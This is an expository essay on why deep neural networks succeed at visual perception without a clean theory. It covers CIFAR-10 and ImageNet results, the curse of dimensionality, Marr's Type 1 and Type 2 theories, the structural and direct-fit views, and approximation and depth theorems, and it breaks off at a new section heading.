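# Why deep networks succeed at perception without a clean mathematical account

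## What is there to explain about networks that recognise images?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. For more than a decade, such networks have been the standard way for computers to recognise what is in a photograph, and they do much the same for speech and other sounds. Engineers can write down every operation a network performs, but nobody has proved, from a description of photographs and of the network, that it will get most of the photographs right. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the prospects for a theory but concede that no unified framework yet explains why networks work. Some researchers expect to find provable mathematical structure behind this success, while others suspect that networks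 have fitted many particulars about photographs and human judgement that have no short description.

### Pixels and labels

A perceptual task takes raw sensory data as input, such as the colours in a picture or the air pressure at each instant of a recording, and its correct answer usually comes from human judgement. The standard example is recognising a dog in a photograph. A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). A program receives the list and must return a word. The word is right if people who look at the picture would agree with it, and no instrument can check whether the picture shows a dog independently of their judgement.

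Recognising images is very unlike finding the shortest route between two towns, where a formula defines the correct answer. Nobody can write down a formula for "dog" or "cat" in pixels. If the dog moves a little to the left, a large share of the pixel values change, and if a cloud passes, all of them do. Pictures of a black dog on snow and a white dog on a dark sofa differ at almost every pixel, whereas pictures of a dog and a cat on the same sofa may match over most of their area.

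Early researchers in artificial intelligence tried to write rules for recognising images by hand. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2020) recalls "blocks world", a setting in which every object was a rectangular solid, all the solids had the same paint and the lighting never varied. Programs that worked there failed on scenes with complicated shapes, varied surfaces and uncontrolled light, and Sejnowski raises the possibility that no model with only a few variables fits the real world. With learning, researchers instead collect pictures that people have labelled and have a computer search for a function that reproduces the labels.

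### What a network computes, and how training sets it

The simplest useful network has a single intermediate layer. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes it in this form:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Here x is the list of pixel values. Each w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·x is the sum of all the pixels, each multiplied by its weight. Each b shifts that sum up or down. The function σ is fixed, simple and non-linear, such as the one that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. The a's combine the m results into one output. Without σ, the whole expression would reduce to one weighted sum of the pixels, however many terms it had. A deep network passes the outputs of one such layer to another of the same kind, often dozens of times. Its last layer produces one score for each possible label,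 and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

The parameters (all the a's, b's and w's together, usually written θ) start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training improves them by means of a loss, L(θ), a single number that measures how far the network's scores are from the labels that people gave. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), lists how steeply the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction:

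new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a small batch of images at a time and repeats the step many thousands of times. A researcher can record every weight at every moment, and Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to the complex way that simple parts interact over a long training run, on data that no one has been able to describe simply.

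A network's training error is the share of the training images that it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among images not used in training. A program that stored each training image with its label would have a training error of zero but would be useless on new photographs. Good performance on data outside the training set is called generalisation, and it is the only kind of good performance that a user of the network cares about.

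### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled photographs. The smaller, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 colour images, 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. People also make mistakes on images this small. About 51 people have labelled each test image, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that if one person's label is drawn at random for each image, 5.1 per cent of those labels are wrong.

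ImageNet is much larger. The full collection has some 14 million images, but in most papers, and here, the name means the 1,000-class subset used in an annual competition. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain how they gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online workers check them, with one accepted label for each image. The 2012 edition has 1,431,167 images, about 1.28 million of them for training.

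Photographs often contain several things, so the competition let each program make five guesses per image and counted an error only if none matched the accepted label. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning "top-5" error as 28.2 per cent in 2010, before deep networks entered. The error fell to 16.4 per cent in 2012 with AlexNet, a deep network, and to 2.25 per cent in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A person who had practised on the images had an error of 5.1 per cent on a sample of 1,500.

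*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) was the first publication to report a network with an error rate below that human figure. It cautioned that the result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, because some of the human errors came from not knowing that a class was on the list, and others from having to make fine distinctions, such as those between ImageNet's 120 breeds of dog.

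### The curse of dimensionality

To see why 1.28 million examples might seem too few, suppose we know only that a function depends on some number of variables, each of which can take ten values. Its value for one combination of these then gives no hint of its value for any other, so the only way to learn the function is to see an example of every combination.

| Number of variables | Examples needed |
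|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 3,072 (one CIFAR-10 image) | 10³⁰⁷² |
| 442,368 (one colour photograph of 384 by 384 pixels) | 10⁴⁴²³⁶⁸ |

A grid with ten values for each of 100 variables has 10¹⁰⁰ points, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would not fill such a grid for five variables, and those of ImageNet would fill one for six but not for seven. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It also affects model size, since a model that can represent an arbitrary function of many variables needs an astronomical number of parameters.

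If the function is smooth, each example also covers its neighbours, which reduces the number of examples needed, but not nearly enough. Even if two values per variable sufficed instead of ten, learning a function of CIFAR-10 images would still take about 10⁹²⁵ examples. Since networks learn from tens of thousands, we must drop the assumption that the function could be anything. Photographs are a tiny and very regular part of all possible arrays of pixels, people do not label them at random, and something about networks and their training must suit these regularities. Researchers disagree about what the regularities are and whether anyone can state them briefly.

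### Representation, optimisation, generalisation

Theorists usually divide the puzzle into three questions. Tomaso Poggio, Andrzej Banburski and Qianli Liao used this division in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019), and the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still starts from it.

Can a network of practical size represent the right function, so that some setting of its parameters gives nearly the answers people would give? The limit on size makes this hard, because a network of unlimited size could have a separate part for every point of the grid. Ye describes a balance between how closely a model can approximate any function in a given class and how few parameters it needs to do so.

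Gradient descent follows only the local slope of the loss, so in principle it could stop at a poor setting of a deep network's parameters. Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, avoids this problem because its loss is shaped like a bowl, and every downhill path ends at the bottom. It also has an explicit formula for the best parameters. Sejnowski recalls that even the small networks of the 1980s seldom got stuck. Their error would hardly change for a long while and then drop sharply. He explains that when there are very many parameters, most places where the slope is zero are saddles, from which some direction still leads down.

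One thing to explain is why the function a network learns also works on new images. Networks commonly have far more parameters than training examples, and a model with that much freedom should fit the examples it has seen and fail on the rest. The networks of the 1980s generalised from the data available, although bounds from older statistical theory implied that they should not have.

These questions can be studied separately, but a satisfactory theory needs answers that fit together. A proof that good parameters exist is no help if gradient descent never gets near them, and zero training error shows that optimisation has succeeded but not how the network will perform on new photographs. Simon and colleagues describe how researchers first asked what simple models can represent, then asked when learning from finite samples generalises, and now find that they cannot answer either question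 for deep networks without studying the course of training and the structure of the data. In the McGovern Institute's *Looking into the black box of deep learning networks*, Poggio compares deep learning to electricity "after Volta discovered the battery, but before Maxwell", because useful devices exist without the equations to explain them.

### How well machines see in late 2026

Researchers now score networks on ImageNet by "top-1" accuracy, which allows one guess per image. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 per cent for a network trained on ImageNet alone. Higher scores exist, but they have begun to reflect errors in the labels more than the ability of the networks. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the 50,000 validation images and judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong. By their count, 48,114 of the images show something from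 the thousand classes, and the original label matches an object in the image for 43,964 of these. A perfect recogniser could therefore agree with the original labels on at most 91.4 per cent of those 48,114 images.

EVA-02, the best classifier in their comparison, agrees 91.3 per cent of the time, but it is not that perfect recogniser. When an image has one valid label and the original label was wrong, EVA-02 gives the corrected label in only 35.6 per cent of cases. The totals add up only if it repeats the mistaken label for at least about a third of all mislabelled images. Presumably it learned the labellers' habits from the training set.

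General-purpose models, which take in both text and images and have no special training for these thousand classes, do worse on this test. GPT-5.4 scored 72.5 per cent on the original labels and 77.6 per cent on the corrected ones. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with human scores on a wider range of tasks. The model was level with people at reading text in images (98.1 against 98.0) and ahead on documents and charts (92.8 against 89.3). It was behind at counting (82.7 against 94.0) and recognition (77.0 against 98.9), and far behind at microscopy and pathology (23.8 against 82.0). They chose benchmarks on which current models still had room to improve, so the recognition score reflects difficult pictures rather than ordinary photographs.

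The same caution applies more strongly to *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It started with 2,876 visual questions that three people had independently answered correctly, then excluded those that models already solved. The best of the eight models tested, again GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6 per cent of the remaining questions correctly at least once in three tries. No model passed 27.5 per cent on the counting questions. The test cannot show how often a model errs in daily use, but it does establish that in November 2026 people could still see and count some simple things that the strongest models tested got wrong.

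Precision is another weak point. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models look at images and then write a program that drew the answer, such as an object's outline, without further access to the pixels. The best model scored 65.2 out of 100, and all ten scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher on getting the content roughly right than on placing it accurately. Part of that gap may exist because drawing by program is awkward.

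*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on 544 elementary questions, 316 of which include an image. Some leading model had got each question wrong at least once in the spring or summer of 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 per cent correctly on a single try, while individual people, working without tools, scored 90.8 per cent on the quarter of the questions that they attempted. The best model therefore no longer trails a typical person on questions like these, but it is less consistent on pictures than on mathematics. It answered all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries for 90.2 per cent of the visual groups and 98.3 per cent of the mathematical ones.

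Across the 18 models in the study, 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested other models on other tasks, attributes 53 per cent of failures to perception. Kelly and colleagues also found that people did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and logical ones, while the order was reversed for the models. Longer reasoning also does little to improve performance on visual questions. When they cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical questions and by 3.1 on visual ones.

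## What are the two views, and what would each have to show?

Researchers disagreed about whether perception has a short explanation long before deep networks could recognise photographs. The vision researcher David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that researchers should first work out what a solution to such a problem computes and why, before looking for an algorithm to compute it. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The transform has a complete mathematical theory, which stays the same whichever of several algorithms is used to compute it. Marr called this kind of theory a Type 1 theory.

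Marr suspected that some problems have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". His candidate was protein folding, in which a long chain of amino acids twists into a particular shape. Only a few of the forces on the chain are decisive at any moment, and different forces become decisive as the chain folds. A simplified theory has to ignore some forces, so it fails when one of those becomes important. Marr thought the most promising work of the time simulated the chain in detail until it settled.

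Marr saw the two types as ends of a spectrum and expected vision to need both. He classified a method for recovering an object's shape from its shading as Type 1. He doubted that a single theory would ever explain how people separate an object from its background, because a program for this would need many unrelated facts about how matter holds together and how it looks.

Marr also saw that nobody can be sure a problem belongs at the Type 2 end. Finding a clean theory shows that it does not, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. A large, clumsy program that works, such as a trained network, may have a simple theory underneath its details. Trained networks do pass the one test Marr set for such programs, which was that they should perform well, since they might have no other virtue.

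### The structural view

Both sides agree that images and their labels have some structure. The physicist Daniel Roberts (2021) shows why they must in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*. Nine pixels, each black or white, can form 2⁹ = 512 images. If each image can have one of two labels, there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to label the whole set. When a learning method has seen some of the images and predicts the label of a new one, every labelling that makes the prediction right has a counterpart that agrees on the images already seen but makes it wrong. So no method beats guessing on new images when its accuracy is averaged over all labellings. This is the no-free-lunch theorem. Networks do far better than guessing, so the labels people give must have structure that the vast majority of possible labellings lack.

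The structural view is that mathematicians can briefly explain why deep networks succeed at perception. Roberts takes physics as the precedent. If any combination of 100 particles could interact in its own way, there would be about 2¹⁰⁰ possible interactions, and physicists would have to perform nearly every possible experiment to measure them. If particles interact only in pairs, there are 4,950 interactions, and if they sit in a line and affect only their neighbours, there are 99. Roberts uses "sparsity" for the general principle that a useful theory has far fewer parameters than the number of experiments it describes.

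Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a similar principle for deep learning, which they call compositional sparsity. A function of d variables has this property if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on at most a small, constant number of variables, and if the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than a power of d. For example, adding up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,071 additions of two numbers each. Danhofer and colleagues argue that deep networks succeed because nearly all functions of practical interest have this form, and because a network's layers can follow the same sequence of small steps.

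Other theorists propose different kinds of structure. Some suppose that real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and others that the right answer depends on only a few weighted sums of the input. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, start from symmetry, stability under small deformations and the separation of coarse from fine scales. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, studies locality and hierarchy, in which large features are made of smaller ones. These proposals are compatible, but they make different claims about photographs, and each has to be checked.

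### The empirical view

The neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, think that searching for a few underlying rules is often a mistake. In their account, brains and artificial networks both adjust an enormous number of parameters to fit an enormous number of examples well. Both then handle a new case by its closeness to earlier examples, without modeling the process that produced those examples. Hasson and colleagues call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding the problems it solves.

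Hasson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment. They trained a network with about 180,600 parameters to predict the height of a sine wave from 10,000 examples, all between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did. It failed badly on points outside the range, out to −15 and 15, while the formula, with its single parameter, remained exact. They then replaced the curve outside the original range with a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and gave the same network 30,000 examples from the whole range. The network could now predict new points across the whole range. The sine formula was useless outside the original range, and no other formula could take its place.

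With enough examples, a network need not discover a rule, because almost every new case falls among the old ones. Hasson and colleagues call the region the examples cover the interpolation zone. They say that, to generalise, a model with a great many parameters needs a structured world, dense and wide sampling of that world, enough internal dimensions to encode it, a suitable training objective, and a constraint that keeps the model from fitting wildly between examples.

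The computer scientist Richard Sutton goes further in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He argues that general methods that improve with more computation have outperformed methods built on human insight.

The sine experiment shows what direct fit would look like, but it is weak evidence that networks handle photographs this way. Hasson and colleagues drew the outer part of the curve at random, so they knew in advance that no rule existed. They also used only one variable, so 30,000 points covered the line very densely. The curse of dimensionality rules out such coverage for photographs.

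Their main real example, the face-recognition network FaceNet, has the same difficulty. It has 140 million parameters and turns the 145,200 numbers in a picture of a face into 128 coordinates that place pictures of the same person close together. It was trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. But even a grid with two values for each coordinate has about 3 × 10³⁸ points, so 200 million pictures cannot fill this smaller space either. Direct fit can work for faces only if faces vary in far more limited ways than 128 independent coordinates would allow. Hasson and colleagues accept this, since the first requirement they list is a structured world. The dispute is over whether anyone can describe that structure more briefly than by training a network on it.

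### A short recipe with a long result

Some neuroscientists take a position between the two views. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, its knowledge of many kinds of object in many kinds of scene is stored in millions of weights. The code is much easier to understand than the weights. These neuroscientists conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning may likewise be far simpler than the connections that result.

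Hasson and colleagues agree with much of this. They reject the common description of networks as black boxes, because engineers specify every part of a network and can inspect the result. They argue that a network looks opaque only to someone who expects to find human-readable rules inside. Evolutionary theory is also short and explains a vast range of organisms, yet nobody can use it to predict what will be alive in a million years. Sejnowski combines the views differently. He doubts simple models of the world, but he expects a mathematical theory of networks to explain how they function and lead to better networks.

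The trouble with this middle position is that 100 lines of code are not a full explanation. Hasson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. The network fitted the training set almost perfectly but could not label new pictures, although the same network trained on the correct labels could. The code was the same both times, so the difference came from the data. "Photographs, with the labels people would give them" is a short description, but it only names the data. Simon and colleagues, answering critics who want a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning, say that the field needs both.

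### Three meanings of "theory"

People who disagree about whether deep learning has a theory often want different things. Mathematicians usually want a proof that covers every case meeting certain conditions. Frank Rosenblatt proved such a theorem for the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the 1950s. According to Sejnowski, Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the machine's parameters classifies new inputs correctly, and there are enough examples, the learning procedure will find it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert later showed that a perceptron can represent only categories that a single weighted sum can separate. Rosenblatt's theorem was sound, but it did not help with photographs of dogs and cats, which cannot be separated that way.

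Physicists tend to want a law that predicts typical behaviour. Favero, for example, describes how a network's error on new data falls as the number of training examples P grows:

error ∝ P^(−β)

If β is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the error. Such a law may be accurate for ordinary networks and data even though someone could invent a case where it fails. Simon and colleagues hope to find laws of this kind through what they call learning mechanics, and they prefer accurate predictions of the average case to proofs about the worst case.

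A third group wants to explain what a single trained network computes, such as which internal parts respond to whiskers and how later layers use those parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take trained networks apart to find such parts. They have found many, but Simon and colleagues observe that the results are still mostly qualitative.

A theory in one of these senses need not be a theory in the others. Marr gives the example of Béla Julesz's proposal that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of their brightness differ. The rule fitted a great deal of data, but Julesz then found textures that differed in these statistics and still looked the same. Marr concluded that people use a collection of rather messy grouping processes, and that a rule can predict very well without describing the process that produces what it predicts.

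### What would support the structural view

To establish the structural view, its supporters would have to do three things:

1. Name a property of images that they can define without reference to networks, and that they can measure.
2. Prove that ordinary training, with realistic numbers of images and parameters, succeeds when the property holds and fails when it does not.
3. Predict the behaviour of new networks, or design a network from the theory that matches trained ones.

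Test 1 guards against circularity. If "structured" means only "learnable by a deep network", then saying that networks succeed because images are structured explains nothing. Some data must also lack the property, which is a problem for compositional sparsity. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time is compositionally sparse, because a program amounts to a circuit of small parts with a few inputs each. Dog recognition is therefore compositionally sparse if a computer can do it in a reasonable time, but so are functions that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn from examples. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this and list as an open question which compositionally sparse functions networks can learn.

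Test 2 requires proof in both directions because a condition that is sufficient but not necessary might have nothing to do with why real networks succeed. It also specifies ordinary training because much of the work on functions that depend on a few weighted sums concerns two-layer networks trained by special procedures. Danhofer and colleagues note that even a seemingly harmless assumption, such as using each example only once, can completely change how many examples training needs. We may therefore learn little about the networks people use from a proof about a more convenient setup.

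The demand is strict but not absurd, because Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, have met part of it. They studied a network in which each unit combines only neighbouring pieces of the input, and they measured the data with a quantity from quantum physics called entanglement. To find it, they cut the input into two parts and arrange the statistics that link inputs to labels in a large table, with a row for each state of one part and a column for each state of the other. A standard calculation gives the table's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which are never negative. The entanglement across the cut is

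−(ρ₁ ln ρ₁ + ρ₂ ln ρ₂ + …), where ρᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The entanglement is zero when a single pattern of rows multiplied by a single pattern of columns reproduces the table, and it grows as the two parts depend on each other in more complicated ways. Alexander and colleagues proved that their network can predict accurately if and only if the entanglement is low across a fixed set of cuts, each separating one unbroken block of the input from the rest. For a network with R units in each layer's basic block, the limit is not much more than ln R, or about 8 when R is 3,000. In a random table, the entanglement would grow in proportion to the size of the smaller part, reaching the thousands for an input of 4,096 numbers cut in half.

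Experiments with more common networks were consistent with the theorem. Accuracy was higher on data with lower entanglement, and it improved when Alexander and colleagues rearranged the input so that the two sides of each cut depended less on each other. This work does not fully pass tests 1 and 2, for three reasons. The theorem applies to a network with an uncommon non-linearity, and it shows that good parameters exist but not that gradient descent finds them. The cuts also follow the network's own wiring, so the property's definition is not entirely independent of networks.

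Test 3 is there because a theorist who already knows that a network works can usually find a property of the data that seems to account for it. Predicting something that nobody has yet measured is much harder, and so is building a network whose parts come from the theory. For example, Favero and his co-workers modelled images and sentences as hierarchies of parts. From this they predicted that diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, would change abruptly partway through the process. They then found the change in models of both images and language. This is good evidence for hierarchy in natural data, but it falls far short of predicting how many photographs a network will get right.

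### What would support the empirical view

The empirical view needs positive evidence too. "Nobody has found a theory" is true, but Marr explained why it proves little. Its supporters would have to do the following:

4. Show that success follows the match to particular data or human judgements, and falls when the match is broken.
5. Show that short descriptions keep falling short of trained networks.
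6. Explain why the same methods also work on sound, text and proteins.

Both views predict that a network will fail on strange inputs, so such failures are not enough for test 4. Roberts points out that any label that means something to people must be related to the properties of the picture, so removing all those properties would defeat any method. A useful experiment changes the particulars and leaves the general regularities alone. For example, Hasson and colleagues argue that if FaceNet were trained only on Western faces, it would recognise East Asian faces poorly, as do people who grew up seeing only Western ones. All faces have the same basic layout, and light falls on them in the same way, so a network that relied only on these general facts should transfer easily to East Asian faces. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that it had learned the particular range of faces in its training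 set. The mistaken ImageNet labels that EVA-02 repeats are similar evidence about human judgement, because nothing in the pictures makes those labels right.

Test 5 is the hardest to pass because supporters of the empirical view have to back up their claim that no short description exists. One failed attempt to find one is weak evidence. A long run of failures would be stronger evidence, provided that each attempt had the same training images as the network it was competing with and that the gap stopped closing as the descriptions improved. Even then the conclusion would be provisional, because a single success on a given task would overturn it for that task.

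Test 6 is fair because an explanation that depends on the peculiarities of photographs leaves deep learning's other successes unexplained. Hasson and colleagues discuss language as well as faces. GPT-2, a 2019 language model with over 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 8 million documents to predict the next word, and then did well at answering questions and translating. Hasson and colleagues think the same explanation covers both cases: each network fits a dense sample of its own domain, and its goal comes from human behaviour, either the names people give to faces or the words they write.

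That explanation does not extend to proteins. Danhofer and colleagues count protein structure prediction among the breakthroughs of deep learning, and human judgement does not decide a protein's shape. It is also odd that networks now do well on Marr's own example of a problem without a clean theory. A supporter of the empirical view can say this confirms that fitting succeeds where simple theories fail. But the no-free-lunch theorem still applies, so proteins, speech and photographs must all differ from the arbitrary labellings that no method can learn. Alexander and colleagues note that deep learning fails completely on some kinds of data, and they contrast images, text and audio with tables that mix unrelated kinds of information. An adequate answer to test 6 would explain the failures as well as the successes. If the answer were a property that sound, text, proteins and photographs share,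 it would support the structural view more than the empirical one.

### How both views could be partly right

Marr's spectrum allows several kinds of mixed answer. Short principles might explain how a network finds edges and simple shapes, while telling two breeds of dog apart depends on thousands of details that don't follow from any principle. Or a theory might account for most of a network's accuracy on small, simple pictures but much less of it on ImageNet. There could also be an accurate law for how error falls with more data but no short explanation of what any one trained network computes.

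For this reason, most of the tests do not conflict. Photographs may have a measurable property that makes them learnable (test 1), and networks may also lose accuracy when the faces or the labelling habits change (test 4). A theorist could pass test 3 by predicting the error of new networks even if every short description of their contents still failed test 5's comparison. The two views conflict directly only when somebody designs a network from a theory and compares it with a trained one on the same images. If the designed network does as well, the claim that short descriptions fall short is false for those images, and if it does worse, the size of the gap measures how much the theory leaves out.

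## What has been proved about the functions deep networks can represent and learn?

Test 2 requires a proof that ordinary training succeeds when images have some stated property. A network cannot learn a function that none of its parameter settings can represent, so theorists first studied which functions networks can represent. Most of their theorems are about representation, and those about learning are less encouraging.

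### Universal approximation

George Cybenko proved the best-known result in 1989. He showed that for any continuous function of d variables, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with a single intermediate layer stays within ε of the function everywhere, as long as σ is continuous and tends to 0 on one side and 1 on the other. Leshno and colleagues later proved that a continuous σ works exactly when it is not a polynomial (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*).

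With one variable, we can build such a network by hand. Suppose the function never changes faster than its input, and the tolerance is 0.1. We cut the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts and give each part a unit that switches from 0 to 1 where the part begins. We then multiply each unit's output by the amount the function has changed since the previous part began. The sum is a step function that stays within 0.1 of the original function. With d variables, the same method needs 10^d parts, which for a CIFAR-10 image is again an impractical 10³⁰⁷².

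Cybenko's own proof avoids the grid. He assumed that such networks could not closely approximate some continuous function, and derived a contradiction. This shows that a good network exists, but not how many units it has or whether gradient descent would find it. The theorem also covers functions that give photographs nonsensical labels, so it cannot explain why networks do well with sensible ones. Polynomials can approximate every continuous function too, but that doesn't mean they would be good at recognising dogs.

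### What depth adds

Since one layer is enough in principle, theorists asked what further layers contribute. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a very simple answer using the "tent" function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

t(x) = 2x for x between 0 and ½, and 2(1 − x) for x between ½ and 1

Two small layers compute the tent function exactly, as σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. If a second copy of these layers takes this output as its input, it produces a complete tent over each half of the interval, because its input covers the whole range from 0 to 1 in each half. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks, so k copies make a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) peaks.

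Some functions that a small deep network can represent would require far more units in a shallow one. Adding two functions made of straight pieces at most adds their numbers of pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can multiply them. Telgarsky used this to show that a network with l layers of m units has at most (2m)^l pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of units per layer. He then took 2^k evenly spaced points and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. A network with two units in each of 2k layers labels every point correctly. For k = 43, that network has 172 units, while a network with only two layers gets at least a sixth of the points wrong even with 524,288 units in each layer.

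In *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), Telgarsky extended this to any number of variables and to other kinds of unit, including units that pick the largest of several inputs, which many image-recognition networks use. For every k there is a function that a network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units computes exactly, but that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate well. Mukherjee and Talukdar also describe a result by Eldan and Shamir that some functions of d variables need only a moderate number of units with two intermediate layers, but exponentially many (in d) with one.

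These theorems prove that depth can help, but the sawtooth is a poor model of recognition. With k copies its slope is 2^k, so a tiny change in the input can move it from a peak to a trough, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when it is slightly brighter. Telgarsky acknowledged that his functions were a small collection, far from representative of functions in general. He also proved that depth does not help with arbitrary labels. When the points far outnumber the parameters, then for most random labellings, every network of a given design mislabels at least a quarter of the points.

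The advantage also depends on how we measure a network's size. Telgarsky counted units, whereas *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the size of the weights, compounded from layer to layer. It proves that, at every depth, the size needed to represent the sawtooth by this measure grows exponentially with the number of copies. A few units can produce the sawtooth only because each layer amplifies the one before. If training tends to find solutions with small weights, as theorists have shown in several simpler settings, it is unlikely to find functions like this one.

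### Compositional sparsity

Depth is more likely to matter for photographs if the task breaks down into steps. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out what a network gains in that case, and their idea became the compositional sparsity of Danhofer and colleagues. We can draw a function with this property as a graph. The inputs are nodes at the bottom, and each constituent, one of the simpler functions that make up the whole, is a node with an arrow from every quantity it uses. The arrows never form a loop, and the last node gives the function's output. Sparsity means only a few arrows enter each constituent.

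Here is an example with eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

It has seven constituents of two variables each, in three levels. Multiplying eight numbers takes this form, with every h a multiplication. For such functions, provided that the constituents change at a limited rate, Danhofer and colleagues restate the theorem as follows. A network with one intermediate layer needs a number of parameters of order ε^(−d) to come within ε of the function. A deep network with the same graph as the function needs a number of order d·ε^(−2). Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 takes:

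| Inputs | One intermediate layer | Deep network with the same graph |
|---|---|---|
| d = 8 | 100,000,000 | 800 |
| d = 3,072 | 10³⁰⁷² | 307,200 |

The proof approximates each constituent separately. Each is a function of only two variables, so even the crude grid can approximate it with about 10 × 10 = 100 units, and there are seven constituents (the formula rounds d − 1 up to d). The errors must also stay bounded as they pass through the layers. The inputs to h₅ are slightly wrong, but h₅ changes at a limited rate, so its output error is at most a limited multiple of the input error, plus the error from approximating h₅ itself.

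That multiple is one of the constants in the theorem, and it is not negligible. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, bounds the total error by L·K^(L−1)·ε when there are L levels and each can multiply an error by K. With three levels and K = 2, the total can reach 12ε. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 then requires an accuracy of 1/120 from each constituent, which raises the 800 to roughly 100,000. The shallow network's figure also rises for steeper functions, so the gap remains, but 800 is not an estimate of a real network's size.

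The shallow network's 100 million units are the best possible guarantee for all functions that change at a limited rate, but particular functions can need far fewer. For example, the sum of eight positive numbers is compositionally sparse, and a single unit can compute it. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that if a function contains little rapid oscillation, a shallow network's mean squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of units, whatever the number of variables. Smoothness also reduces the number of units needed. In the original theorem, if the constituent functions have m continuous derivatives, the two counts become ε^(−d/m) and (d − 1)·ε^(−2/m). With eight inputs and eight derivatives, these are about 10 and 12, so the deep network has no advantage. Poggio and colleagues wrote only that it "seems natural to assume" that shallow networks need exponentially many units for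 compositional functions, and pointed to particular functions, including Telgarsky's, for which this has been proved.

Poggio and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on photographs. In these networks, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and all units of a kind use the same weights wherever their patch lies. They trained one such network on CIFAR-10 and another in which units at different places could have different weights. Both did much better than networks in which every unit took input from the whole layer below. Poggio and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from the small patches, which give the network a sparse graph, and less from the shared weights. The networks were small, so this is modest evidence, but unlike the theorem, it concerns actual images.

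### A property that every program has

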